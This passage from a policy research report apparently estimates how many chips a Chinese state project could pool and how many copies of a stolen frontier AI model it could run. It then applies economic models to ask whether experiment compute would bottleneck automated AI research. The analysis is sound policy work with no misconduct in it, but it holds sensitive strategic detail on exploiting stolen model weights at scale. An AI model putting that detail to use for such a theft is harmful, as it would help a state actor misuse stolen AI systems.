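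Legal imports could supplement Huawei's output. BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, ended the presumption against licensing exports of H200s and weaker chips to China. BIS now decides case by case, so a change in American policy could stop the supply at short notice.

### Forecasts to 2030

Huawei plans to make its chips seven times as fast over two generations. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's partner, TSMC, largely because export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030, so Huawei has to speed up its chips in ways that don't depend on fitting more transistors into the same area.

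One way is to build bigger chips, which cost more and have more defects. Another is to design them for arithmetic with fewer bits, which helps most with models that tolerate the extra rounding error. Huawei also plans to stack processor layers, but this will not reach its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's version.

Huawei also plans to compensate for slower chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in one system. Nvidia links 72 in a rack, where every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. In Huawei's design, chips that are close together exchange data faster than distant ones. The slower links between distant chips should matter less for running copies of a model than for a large training run, which keeps thousands of chips in constant communication. Each copy needs only a small group of neighbouring chips.

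Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably still be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030, in both chip speed and total output. Computing power sold worldwide has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If Nvidia's output kept growing at that rate, a four-year lag would mean Nvidia produced about 39 times as much computing power as Huawei.

Rhodium Group forecasts the gap between the compute installed in the United States and the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. The projected gap depends on American policy and on how fast China expands its own chip production.

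| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent through large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement on rentals and smuggling, and no more H200 licences | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Rhodium Group estimates that the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 would be 6 to 1 without the strict measures and 12 to 1 with them. If American compute is the same in both cases, the measures would halve what Chinese firms could use, so about half of China's expected compute in 2027 seems to depend on rentals, smuggling and licensed H200s. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between these two cases. Somala and Bye's forecast for Huawei fits weak Chinese chip production better than strong production.

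### Taking chips from their present users

A government could pool more chips than any one company has. *AI 2027*, a published scenario, assumes that China centralises its AI work, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. But Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as currently pursuing several AI goals at once, including efficient models and wide adoption across the economy. A central project would take chips away from some of these.

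The companies have little computing power to spare. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, are short of chips and capital. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek began limiting free users of its chatbot to save computing power. It cut off long conversations, which need more compute, and users noticed daily caps and a new limit on input length.

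A shortage at DeepSeek does not prove that the whole country is short, because DeepSeek is much smaller than ByteDance and the chips it needs may be idle elsewhere. Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that everyday AI services need less than a quarter of the chips inside China. If he was roughly right, the government could take a large share of them without shutting those services down, and this would mainly disrupt Chinese labs' own research and training. But his figure dates from spring 2026, and demand has probably risen since.

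Pooling chips would also be slow and hard to hide. Most of China's chips seem to be in smaller or unidentified sites, and they come from several manufacturers whose hardware needs different software. Copies of a model can work in separate places because they mostly exchange text and code, but a large experiment needs many similar chips with fast connections between them. A government that took over scattered clusters would therefore gain more capacity for running copies than for large experiments. If it took chips from popular services, users might notice as quickly as DeepSeek's users did.

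New chips would be easier to redirect because nobody depends on them yet. If a project took all of Huawei's output for a year, it would gain 214,000 to 300,000 B300e by the end of it, on Somala and Bye's figures. Other Chinese developers would get no new Huawei chips during that year.

### Three cases for a state project

The number of chips a project could use depends on how many are in China, what share of them work and suit the job, and what share of those the government assigns to the project. The cases below are calculations for the end of 2026 and exclude chips rented abroad. The figures for the number of chips in China build on published estimates, but both shares are assumptions.

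The low case uses ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e without any additions. The middle case raises that to 2.5 million with three adjustments:

- about 200,000 H100e for the higher count of Ascend 910Cs that Cottier and Bye use;
- about 200,000 for Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggled chips;
- about 300,000 for Huawei's output from April to August 2026, at 750,000 a year. Later output is left out because chips take around four months to install.

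The high case assumes much more smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips amounting to more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At OpenAI's average of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, that is roughly 1.4 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's median but within its range. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips with this one adds about 900,000 H100e. The high case also includes the larger 910C count and all of Huawei's output from April to December, which brings the total to about 3.5 million H100e.

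| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside China, in H100e | 1.8 million | 2.5 million | 3.5 million |
| The same chips in B300e, at 2.5 to one | 720,000 | 1 million | 1.4 million |
| Share installed, working and suitable | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of those assigned to the project | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **Project's chips in B300e** | **50,000** | **240,000** | **630,000** |
| Project's chips in H100e | 126,000 | 600,000 | 1.6 million |

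In the low case, the government works through one favoured developer and leaves other companies mostly alone. The project would need about one and a half times the compute in the Horinger data centre, which is somewhat more than the 35,000 B300e that Pilz and Khan forecast for DeepSeek. The middle case would need more than seven times Horinger's compute, which probably means requisitioning chips from several large companies. The high case is a national emergency effort. Its 50 per cent share matches a case Parrack considers, in which China puts half its compute into AI research.

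Pilz and Khan project 350,000 B300e for ByteDance's AI lab, which is more than the middle case. But some of ByteDance's capacity is in Malaysia, and the three cases count only chips in China. OpenAI and Anthropic are each projected to have about 1.8 million B300e at the end of 2026. A Chinese project would have about 3 per cent as much as either company in the low case, 13 per cent in the middle case and 35 per cent in the high case.

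The high case has nearly 13 times as many chips as the low one. The share that the government assigns to the project contributes most to that difference, since it varies fivefold while the estimated stock of chips only doubles. Knowing how much disruption the Chinese government would accept would therefore narrow the range more than better chip counts would. The low and high cases are also each less likely than any one of their assumptions, because all three quantities would have to be low or high together.

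The stock figures are too low because they leave out H200s imported under the January rule and chips that Chinese manufacturers other than Huawei have sold since ChinaTalk's count. Measuring in B300e also understates how much inference China's 1.5 million H20s can do, so a project that took a large share of them could run more copies than its B300e total implies.

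## How many copies of a stolen model the chips could run

A short formula turns a state project's 50,000 to 630,000 B300e into a number of copies:

copies = chips running the model × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

A token averages about three quarters of an English word. If a chip produces 1,000 tokens per second in total and each copy generates 50 of them, the chip can run 20 copies, and 100,000 such chips can run 2 million.

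### What determines tokens per chip

Many large models use only a small part of their weights, called the active parameters, to produce each token. The main example in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes about 64 billion operations. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, so it could produce about 11 million tokens per second if arithmetic speed were the only limit. Epoch AI estimates 400,000 tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

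Part of the difference comes from the input, because the model has to process everything a copy reads before the copy can write. Processing input tokens in parallel uses the chips efficiently, but there is eight times as much input as output, so reading still takes most of the arithmetic.

Memory accounts for much of the rest. At 4 bits per weight, K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read the weights for each new token. Serving many copies together, called batching, lets them share each read. In Epoch AI's basic calculation, adding copies to a rack raises its total output until there are about 870. Beyond that, the speed of the chips' arithmetic limits output, and each extra copy only slows the others down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this point at about 130 copies.

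Long texts take up a lot of memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token a copy has read or written, so that it does not have to calculate them again. For K2.6, these results take up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. The chips also have to read them for every new token.

The texts a model is processing also have to fit in memory alongside its weights. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes, enough for K2.6's weights and about 4,500 texts of 128,000 tokens, or 63 per chip. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, enough for the weights and only 31 such texts, or about four per chip. Engineers can reduce the H100s' disadvantage by spreading the model over several servers, but then more data has to travel over the slower links between servers.

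Another remedy is to move stored results out of the chip's own memory. SemiAnalysis describes operators moving them to a server's main memory or to solid-state drives during long agent conversations. A copy waiting for an experiment to finish needs no arithmetic, and its stored results can stay on a drive until it resumes. A project can therefore have several times as many copies as are writing at any one moment.

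Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 measured test runs, in which chips achieved about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. It also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. The figures in the table are Epoch AI's worldwide totals divided by the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips they cover.

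| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second per chip | Copies per chip, each writing 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5,900 | 168 |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 150 | 4 |

The length of the input changes the result about fortyfold. The last row is probably too pessimistic for an automated researcher, because Epoch AI assumed that the model processes the whole input from scratch for each request. A copy that kept its results from one step to the next would avoid most of that work.

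Direct measurements are lower. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* includes June 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A B200 produced 255 output tokens per second and a B300 produced 247, with each user receiving 75 per second. That is about a twentieth of the figure in the table's first row, though the tested model is larger than the one in that row and each user received tokens about twice as fast. SemiAnalysis had no result for 72-chip racks at that speed.

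Software also makes a large difference. On the same test, AMD's MI355X, a competitor to the B200, produced only 91 tokens per second. But doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on the same B200 chips. doubleAI sells this kind of optimisation and tested only one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### Whether inference narrows China's disadvantage

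China trails the United States by less in memory bandwidth (6.2 to 1) than in installed compute (11 to 1), which should help it run models. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has more memory bandwidth relative to its compute than the B300. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 has 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than the 910C, which implies about 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C. That is roughly 4.2 terabytes per second per H100e of compute, compared with 3.2 for the B300.

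The Institute for Progress also found that older Nvidia chips remain competitive at inference. Nvidia advertised its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, as 30 times better at inference than the H200, from the previous Hopper generation. The Institute objects that this figure leaves out the H200's lower price and is based on a workload that needs unusually large networks of chips. The comparison also uses 4-bit models for Blackwell and 8-bit models for the H200, although an H200 can store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8. After correcting for these differences, the Institute estimated that the two generations deliver about the same performance per dollar on many inference workloads, and that Blackwell has up to a fivefold advantage on the workloads that suit it best.

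For a state with a fixed stock of chips, inference per H100e matters more than inference per dollar. If B300s and H200s offer the same bandwidth per dollar, a B300 costs about 1.7 times as much as an H200, but it counts as 2.5 times as much computing power. H200s would therefore do about 1.5 times as much inference per H100e as B300s on workloads where the two chips do the same amount per dollar. Where Blackwell has a fivefold advantage per dollar, B300s would do about 3.3 times as much inference per H100e as H200s.

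Automated researchers would read long texts and run for hours, so their workload probably favours Blackwell. AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many AI agents a system can serve at once. Forkast reports that a rack of GB300s supported 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, roughly 20 times as many as H200s. NVIDIA likewise advertises an advantage of up to 20 times over Hopper. Measuring per megawatt favours newer chips, which use less electricity per operation, and is less relevant to China, which has more trouble getting chips than power. But lower electricity use alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

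Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index supports the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more than arithmetic speed suggests. Li used the index to estimate annual growth of 4.6-fold for agents and 2.6-fold for computing power, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Newer chips presumably brought most of that gain, and American companies get most of the newer chips.

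The 6.2 to 1 ratio therefore seems a fair guide for work on short texts, but the American lead is probably larger for agents working with long texts and could exceed 11 to 1.

Chinese developers are working on the memory problem. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, says it gets 1,589 tokens per second from each Huawei chip, as much as rival models get from a GB300 (Downing, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, 2026). It stores results on solid-state drives to make up for the chip's limited memory. Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese chipmaker, reports that its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected work, including long texts (DIGITIMES, *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests*, 2026). Both sets of results come from the companies themselves. MiniMax also compared different models on different chips, so its figure partly reflects the design of M4.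 Engineers with a stolen model could copy MiniMax's use of drives, but they could not easily redesign the model to suit Huawei's hardware.

### Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, which is the best-known attempt to count copies at a real company. Epoch put OpenAI's compute at about 1.1 million H100e and assumed that 44 per cent, or 480,000 H100e, ran models. It then used two methods to estimate how many tokens these chips produced.

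One estimate started from the hardware. Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 5 to 30 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed, which gives about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. That gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other estimate started from use. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that uses OpenAI's models directly, comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

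Converting tokens into workers is harder, because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words per minute. That is about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But this assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI's other conversion used programming tasks from METR, a research group that records how long people take to do the tasks it sets for AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

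The combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. This is close to the middle of the METR range, so the result reflects the programming-task method more than the thinking-speed method. The phrase "tens of millions", sometimes used for this estimate, fits the thinking-speed method or the top of the METR range better than the median. It may also come from an earlier version of the calculation, because in the same article Epoch AI calls another method's result of 100,000 workers about 500 times smaller than its own, which implies a figure of about 50 million.

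The figure of 100,000 comes from an older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, here 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The method works without any details of the model, but a language model need not use as many operations as a brain to do the same work.

Some earlier forecasts assumed instead that a lab would run its finished model on the chips that trained it. Suppose training took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4 in 2023. The chips then performed about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. If each token takes a trillion operations, they could produce 2.3 million tokens per second, enough for 230,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. This calculation tends to give too many copies because chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when running a model than when training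 one. But it leaves out any chips the lab did not use for training.

Epoch AI's count of digital workers differs from the number of copies running at once, because it compares a full day of model output, 19 trillion tokens, with what a human produces in eight hours. At 50 tokens per second each, OpenAI's chips could have run about 4.4 million copies at once. Epoch AI also counted only work that AI systems could already do, and it did not suggest that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

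### Copies for each project

The calculation below applies the formula to the three project sizes and to a leading American lab with 1.8 million B300e, the number OpenAI and Anthropic are each projected to have at the end of 2026. It assumes that each uses half its chips to run copies, close to OpenAI's 44 per cent. The number of copies is proportional to that share.

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
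|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second per B300e | 90 | 250 | 1,800 |
| Tokens per second while a copy is writing | 75 | 75 | 35 |
| Share of its time a copy spends writing | Two thirds | One third | One third |
| Average tokens per second per copy | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| **Copies per B300e** | **1.8** | **10** | **150** |

The middle value for output per chip is SemiAnalysis's measurement on the B200 and B300. The low value is its result for the AMD chip, which suggests how much output a state might lose by running a model on hardware that suits it less well. The high value is Epoch AI's estimate for 25,000 tokens of input, a typical length for a request from a programming agent. The shares of time spent writing are assumptions. A copy with nothing else to do while it waited for long experiments might write for much less than a third of the time.

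| Project | B300e running copies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Chinese project | 25,000 | 45,000 | 250,000 | 3.8 million |
| Middle Chinese project | 120,000 | 216,000 | 1.2 million | 18 million |
| Large Chinese project | 315,000 | 567,000 | 3.2 million | 47 million |
| Leading American lab | 900,000 | 1.6 million | 9 million | 135 million |

Scaling Epoch AI's 7 million workers by the number of chips gives broadly similar results of about 0.8 million workers for the small project, 3.8 million for the middle one and 10 million for the large one. These figures are about three times those in the middle column, but they count eight-hour working days rather than copies.

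For any one project, the highest estimate is more than 80 times the lowest, while the large project has less than 13 times as many chips as the small one. Uncertainty about the model and how the project would run it therefore matters more than uncertainty about China's chips. The largest source of uncertainty is output per chip.

The middle column may be too high for a stolen frontier model. At the prices Epoch AI cites, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Kimi's developer charges roughly what the model costs to run. GPT-5.5 would then cost nearly four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6. An automated researcher might be even larger than GPT-5.5.

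The table also uses the same output per B300e for Chinese and American chips. If the American lab used large racks of new chips and the Chinese project used a mix of Huawei and older Nvidia chips, the difference in copies would be greater than the difference in B300e.

### More copies or faster copies

A project can also make each copy faster by running fewer of them. A chip produces the most tokens when it serves many users at once, as Tom's Hardware explains, but each user then waits longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis measured this trade-off on B300s running GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters. Its totals appear to include text that agents reread, so the table gives only relative numbers.

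| Tokens per second for each copy | Total output per chip | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 100% | 100% |
| 168 | 43% | 24% |
| 244 | 31% | 12% |

On these figures, speeding up each copy from 93 to 244 tokens per second would reduce the number of copies from 1.2 million to about 140,000 and cut total output by more than two-thirds.

Each copy's speed is also limited. Epoch AI's fit to the test runs includes a delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, mostly from chips exchanging data and starting new calculations. A copy that produced one token per step could therefore not exceed 200 tokens per second, however few copies shared the chips. Speculative decoding raises that limit by producing several tokens per step. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, OpenAI and other leading labs are considering specialised systems from companies such as Cerebras for work that needs very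 fast responses. A Chinese project would probably have few of these systems.

Even a slow copy, writing 75 tokens per second, is about nine times as fast as human thought, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of about eight tokens per second. But the copy may need many more tokens to reach the same conclusion.

Whether fewer, faster copies are better than more, slower ones depends on the work. Finding the cause of a failed training run may take a long series of steps, each depending on the last, and a thousand slow copies cannot finish it a thousand times sooner. A large number of slow copies is well suited to searching through many unrelated ideas. Speed helps less if experiments take up much of the time. If a task involves ten hours of writing and ten hours of waiting for experiments, a copy that writes 2.6 times as fast finishes in about 14 hours instead of 20. A project could use a few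 thousand fast copies to plan the work and many slower ones to carry it out.

### From copies to useful researchers

Epoch AI estimates that leading AI labs employed roughly 10,000 people in total in late 2025. Even the low estimate for the small project, 45,000 copies, is several times that number. But a copy may do much less useful work than a researcher.

The middle project produces about 30 million tokens per second in the middle case, or 2.6 trillion a day, much of it reasoning. Epoch AI derived from METR's tasks that a day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. At that rate, the project's daily output equals 320,000 to 3.2 million days of human work. But those tasks involved programming with clear results. Choosing a research direction or explaining an odd experimental result could take far more tokens, and more reasoning might not improve the answer.

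Agents also use much of their computing power to read. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), a study of traffic through a service that connects customers to many models, found that agents often call a model many times for one task and reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times. Automated agents sent 79 per cent of the service's tokens by November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025. Rereading takes less computation when the system has stored its earlier results, but storing them uses memory that could have served other copies.

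Long tasks give a copy more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task correctly 37 per cent of the time and a 300-step task only 5 per cent of the time. A copy can catch some mistakes by running its code. But a wrong conclusion from an experiment may go unnoticed until someone repeats the experiment, which uses more chips.

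Copies also duplicate each other's work. They share the same weights, so when they see the same results they are likely to suggest many of the same ideas. A project could reduce this overlap by giving copies different instructions, assigning each a separate area and letting them read about each other's failures, but they would then spend more of their time reading reports.

If one in three attempts succeeded and only one success in ten added something that another copy had not already found, the middle project's daily output would shrink from 320,000–3.2 million days of human work to about 11,000–110,000. Even the low end is at least as much as the daily work of everyone employed at the leading labs in 2025, many of whom were not researchers. The same discounts would leave the small project with about 2,300–23,000 days of work. Both discounts are guesses, and no one has published a measurement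 of how much the work of a million copies of one model would overlap.

### How far falling costs would help

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running AI that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as faster than for any other transformative technology. The rate depends heavily on the score, and an earlier Epoch AI summary gave a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

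If the entire fall in price came from using less computing power, a project could run 13 times as many equally capable copies after a year without any new chips. The small project would go from 250,000 copies to more than 3 million. But some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, neither of which would let a state with a fixed stock of chips run more copies.

Much of the rest comes from new models that match an older one's score with fewer active parameters. The stolen model's new owner could improve the software that runs it, and doubleAI's threefold gain suggests that this can help a lot, at least where the existing software is poor. But to get the larger savings, the project would have to train a smaller model, perhaps by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. That training would take chips away from running copies and experiments,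 and the smaller model might do well on benchmarks but be worse at open-ended research.

The most capable models may not get cheaper nearly this fast. Reaching a fixed score costs less each year, but developers often spend the savings on larger models or longer reasoning. Stewart's upper limit for the number of AI agents that could soon exist worldwide is nearly 2 billion, but it assumes they run on cheap models. Epoch AI also expects demand to push up the price of using the largest models. In May 2026 it estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold.

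## Economic models of ideas and experiments in AI research

A project running a million copies of a stolen AI researcher could produce ideas much faster than its remaining chips could test them. How much this would slow the project down depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists have a formula for how much a factory gains from extra workers without extra machines, and people who study automated AI research have borrowed it.

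### The bottleneck argument

Machine learning researchers can seldom work out on paper whether a change to a model will help, so they depend on trial runs. More researchers, or better ones, can design the trials more carefully and waste fewer of them. But once the trials are well designed, additional researchers have no spare chips to test their ideas on. As the easy improvements run out, each new one takes more trials to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would eventually slow, however many copies of the AI researchers were running.

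Tom Davidson describes the argument roughly this way, and then disputes it, in the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. Davidson had well-supplied American labs in mind, but the argument is stronger for a project that starts with few chips.

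### The constant-elasticity formula

The economists' version of the argument uses this formula:

Y = [aL<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)K<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>

Y is the pace of research, L is the amount of research thinking, by people or by copies, and K is experiment compute. All three are measured relative to a leading lab today, which has L = K = Y = 1. The number a sets the weight of thinking. Davidson uses 0.5, so for today's lab 1 per cent more thinking helps as much as 1 per cent more experiment compute. He defends this choice by pointing out that labs pay top researchers very high salaries and that those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input seems to be in surplus.

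The number r describes how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), which is by assumption the same for every mix of inputs.

- When r is above zero, either input can do without the other. At r = 1, a lab with no experiments at all would still work at half of today's pace.
- At r = 0, the exponent 1/r has no value, but as r approaches zero the formula turns into Y = L<sup>a</sup>K<sup>1−a</sup>, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. With a = 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking makes research ten times as fast. There is no ceiling, though a lab with no experiments would make no progress.
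- When r is below zero, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

When r = −0.2, the first term contains L<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 1/L<sup>0.2</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as the amount of thinking, L, grows. With K = 1, that leaves a ceiling of Y = 0.5<sup>1/−0.2</sup> = 0.5<sup>−5</sup> = 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. Unlimited numbers of perfect researchers could therefore make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The table gives the pace for smaller increases in thinking, with experiment compute unchanged.

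| Thinking compared with today | Pace at r = 0 | Pace at r = −0.2 | Pace at r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The values in the three columns are fairly close at ten times today's amount of thinking and far apart at a million times, so a lab would learn little about its ceiling from the first few thousand copies it ran.

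The ceiling on the pace of research is proportional to experiment compute, K. At r = −0.2, a project with a tenth of the experiment compute of today's leading lab could reach at most 3.2 times that lab's current pace, even with unlimited thinking. To match the lab's current pace, the project would need about 81 times as much thinking as the lab at r = −0.2, and ten times as much at r = 0. At r = −0.4 no amount would be enough, because the project's ceiling would be 0.57 times the lab's current pace.

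### When copies and experiments share chips

The ceiling ignores the compute used for thinking, but a thief has to run copies on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research by AI systems but leaves the division of compute among its different roles to future work. The results below are therefore calculations from the formula, not published findings.

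Suppose two projects run the same model, get the same number of copies from each chip and use the same share of their chips for copies. If one has a tenth of the other's chips, it has a tenth of the copies and a tenth of the experiment compute. Its research output is

[a(0.1L)<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)(0.1K)<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup> = [0.1<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup> × [aL<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)K<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup> = 0.1Y

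The r cancels out, so a project with a tenth of the chips does a tenth of the research, whether copies can replace experiments easily or hardly at all. Economists call this property constant returns to scale. The value of r still determines how fast both projects go compared with today.

Unlike AI copies, human researchers don't run on chips, so a chip shortage slows their research less. A lab with as many human researchers as its rival but a tenth of the experiment compute would work at 32 per cent of the rival's pace at r = 0 and 28 per cent at r = −0.2. Once copies do nearly all the thinking on both sides, the lab's pace falls to 10 per cent of its rival's. Automating research would therefore remove much of the help that skilled staff now give a lab short of chips.

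Diminishing returns to parallel effort make the gap smaller. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of progress depends on research output raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. When λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their output less than doubles progress. The larger project has more researchers working at once and loses more effort to duplication. The table uses illustrative values of λ to compare the three Chinese projects with a leading American lab that has 1.8 million B300e.

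| Project | Chips compared with the American lab | Pace if λ = 1 | Pace if λ = 0.7 | Pace if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3% | 3% | 8% | 17% |
| Middle | 13% | 13% | 24% | 37% |
| Large | 35% | 35% | 48% | 59% |

The same ratios show how long the thief would take to repeat the original lab's progress after the theft. If both sides had fixed numbers of chips and went through the same stages of improvement, the middle project would take 7.5 times as long as the lab to reach any stage at λ = 1, and about four times as long at λ = 0.7. Progress that took the lab six months would take the project nearly four years at λ = 1 and about two years at λ = 0.7. This holds whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The project would do better if it could copy the lab's later discoveries, and worse if the lab added chips faster than the project did.

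### The best split of chips

The formula also gives the best way to divide a stock of chips. Let x be the share that runs copies, leaving 1 − x for experiments, and let n be the amount of thinking that each chip supplies when it runs copies. If moving a chip from experiments to copies would raise output, the project should move it, and likewise in the other direction. The best split is the point where the last chip adds as much to research in either use. Setting the two contributions equal gives

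x/(1 − x) = [a/(1 − a)]<sup>1/(1−r)</sup> × n<sup>r/(1−r)</sup>

With a = 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the best split of chips depends only on n and r. If thinking and experiments are complements, r is negative, and so is the exponent r/(1 − r). A rise in n, meaning that each copy needs less compute, then reduces the share of chips that should run copies. The table starts from a point where an even split is best and then lowers the compute each copy needs.

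| Copies per chip | Best share for copies at r = 0.2 | At r = 0 | At r = −0.2 | At r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times as many | 64% | 50% | 41% | 34% |
| 100 times as many | 76% | 50% | 32% | 21% |
| 1,000 times as many | 85% | 50% | 24% | 12% |

When each copy needs fewer chips, the project can do more thinking, and if r is negative, the shortage of experiments limits research more. The project should still run more copies than before. At r = −0.2, cutting the chips needed per copy by a factor of a thousand roughly halves the copies' share of the chips but multiplies their number by about 480.

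The best split does not depend on the total number of chips, so rich and poor projects should divide their chips in the same way if they get the same number of copies per chip. A Chinese project might get fewer because of its hardware. If it got a quarter as many per chip as at the starting point, its best share for copies at r = −0.2 would be 56 per cent instead of 50. The formula also assumes that every chip suits both copies and experiments. This is not true of H20s, so a project with many of them might run more copies than the formula recommends.

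A project loses little from an imperfect split unless copies are extremely cheap. At r = −0.2, a project whose copies had become ten times cheaper would gain only about 2 per cent by moving from an even split to the best one. With copies a thousand times cheaper, it would gain 18 per cent.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on the share of real labs' research spending that goes to inference. However, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1 per cent at the start of that period.

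A rising share for copies is consistent with a negative r. Earlier models were not much use as researchers, so a lab had little reason to give them chips, and the share should rise when copies first become useful. The formula predicts a fall only later, when copies do most of the thinking and keep getting cheaper.

### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

Davidson thinks r is probably between −0.2 and 0. He reports that economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. Based on what AI researchers told him they could do with unlimited skilled help, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. He works back to r from this judgement about the ceiling, and a sceptic could reasonably accept a lower one.

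He also doubts that the economists' figures apply. Their studies count workers but don't account for whether the workers become smarter or think faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. Both sides have the same model on the day of the theft, so they benefit equally from its abilities at first. Afterwards, the side that improves the model sooner benefits more, and that is probably the side with more chips.

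Longer studies also tend to find values of r closer to zero than shorter ones do. One explanation is that firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of workers and machines. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. A project short of chips would have a stronger reason to reorganise, but it would also have to adapt to an unfamiliar model without the original lab's tools.

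Three of his arguments concern the experiments themselves.

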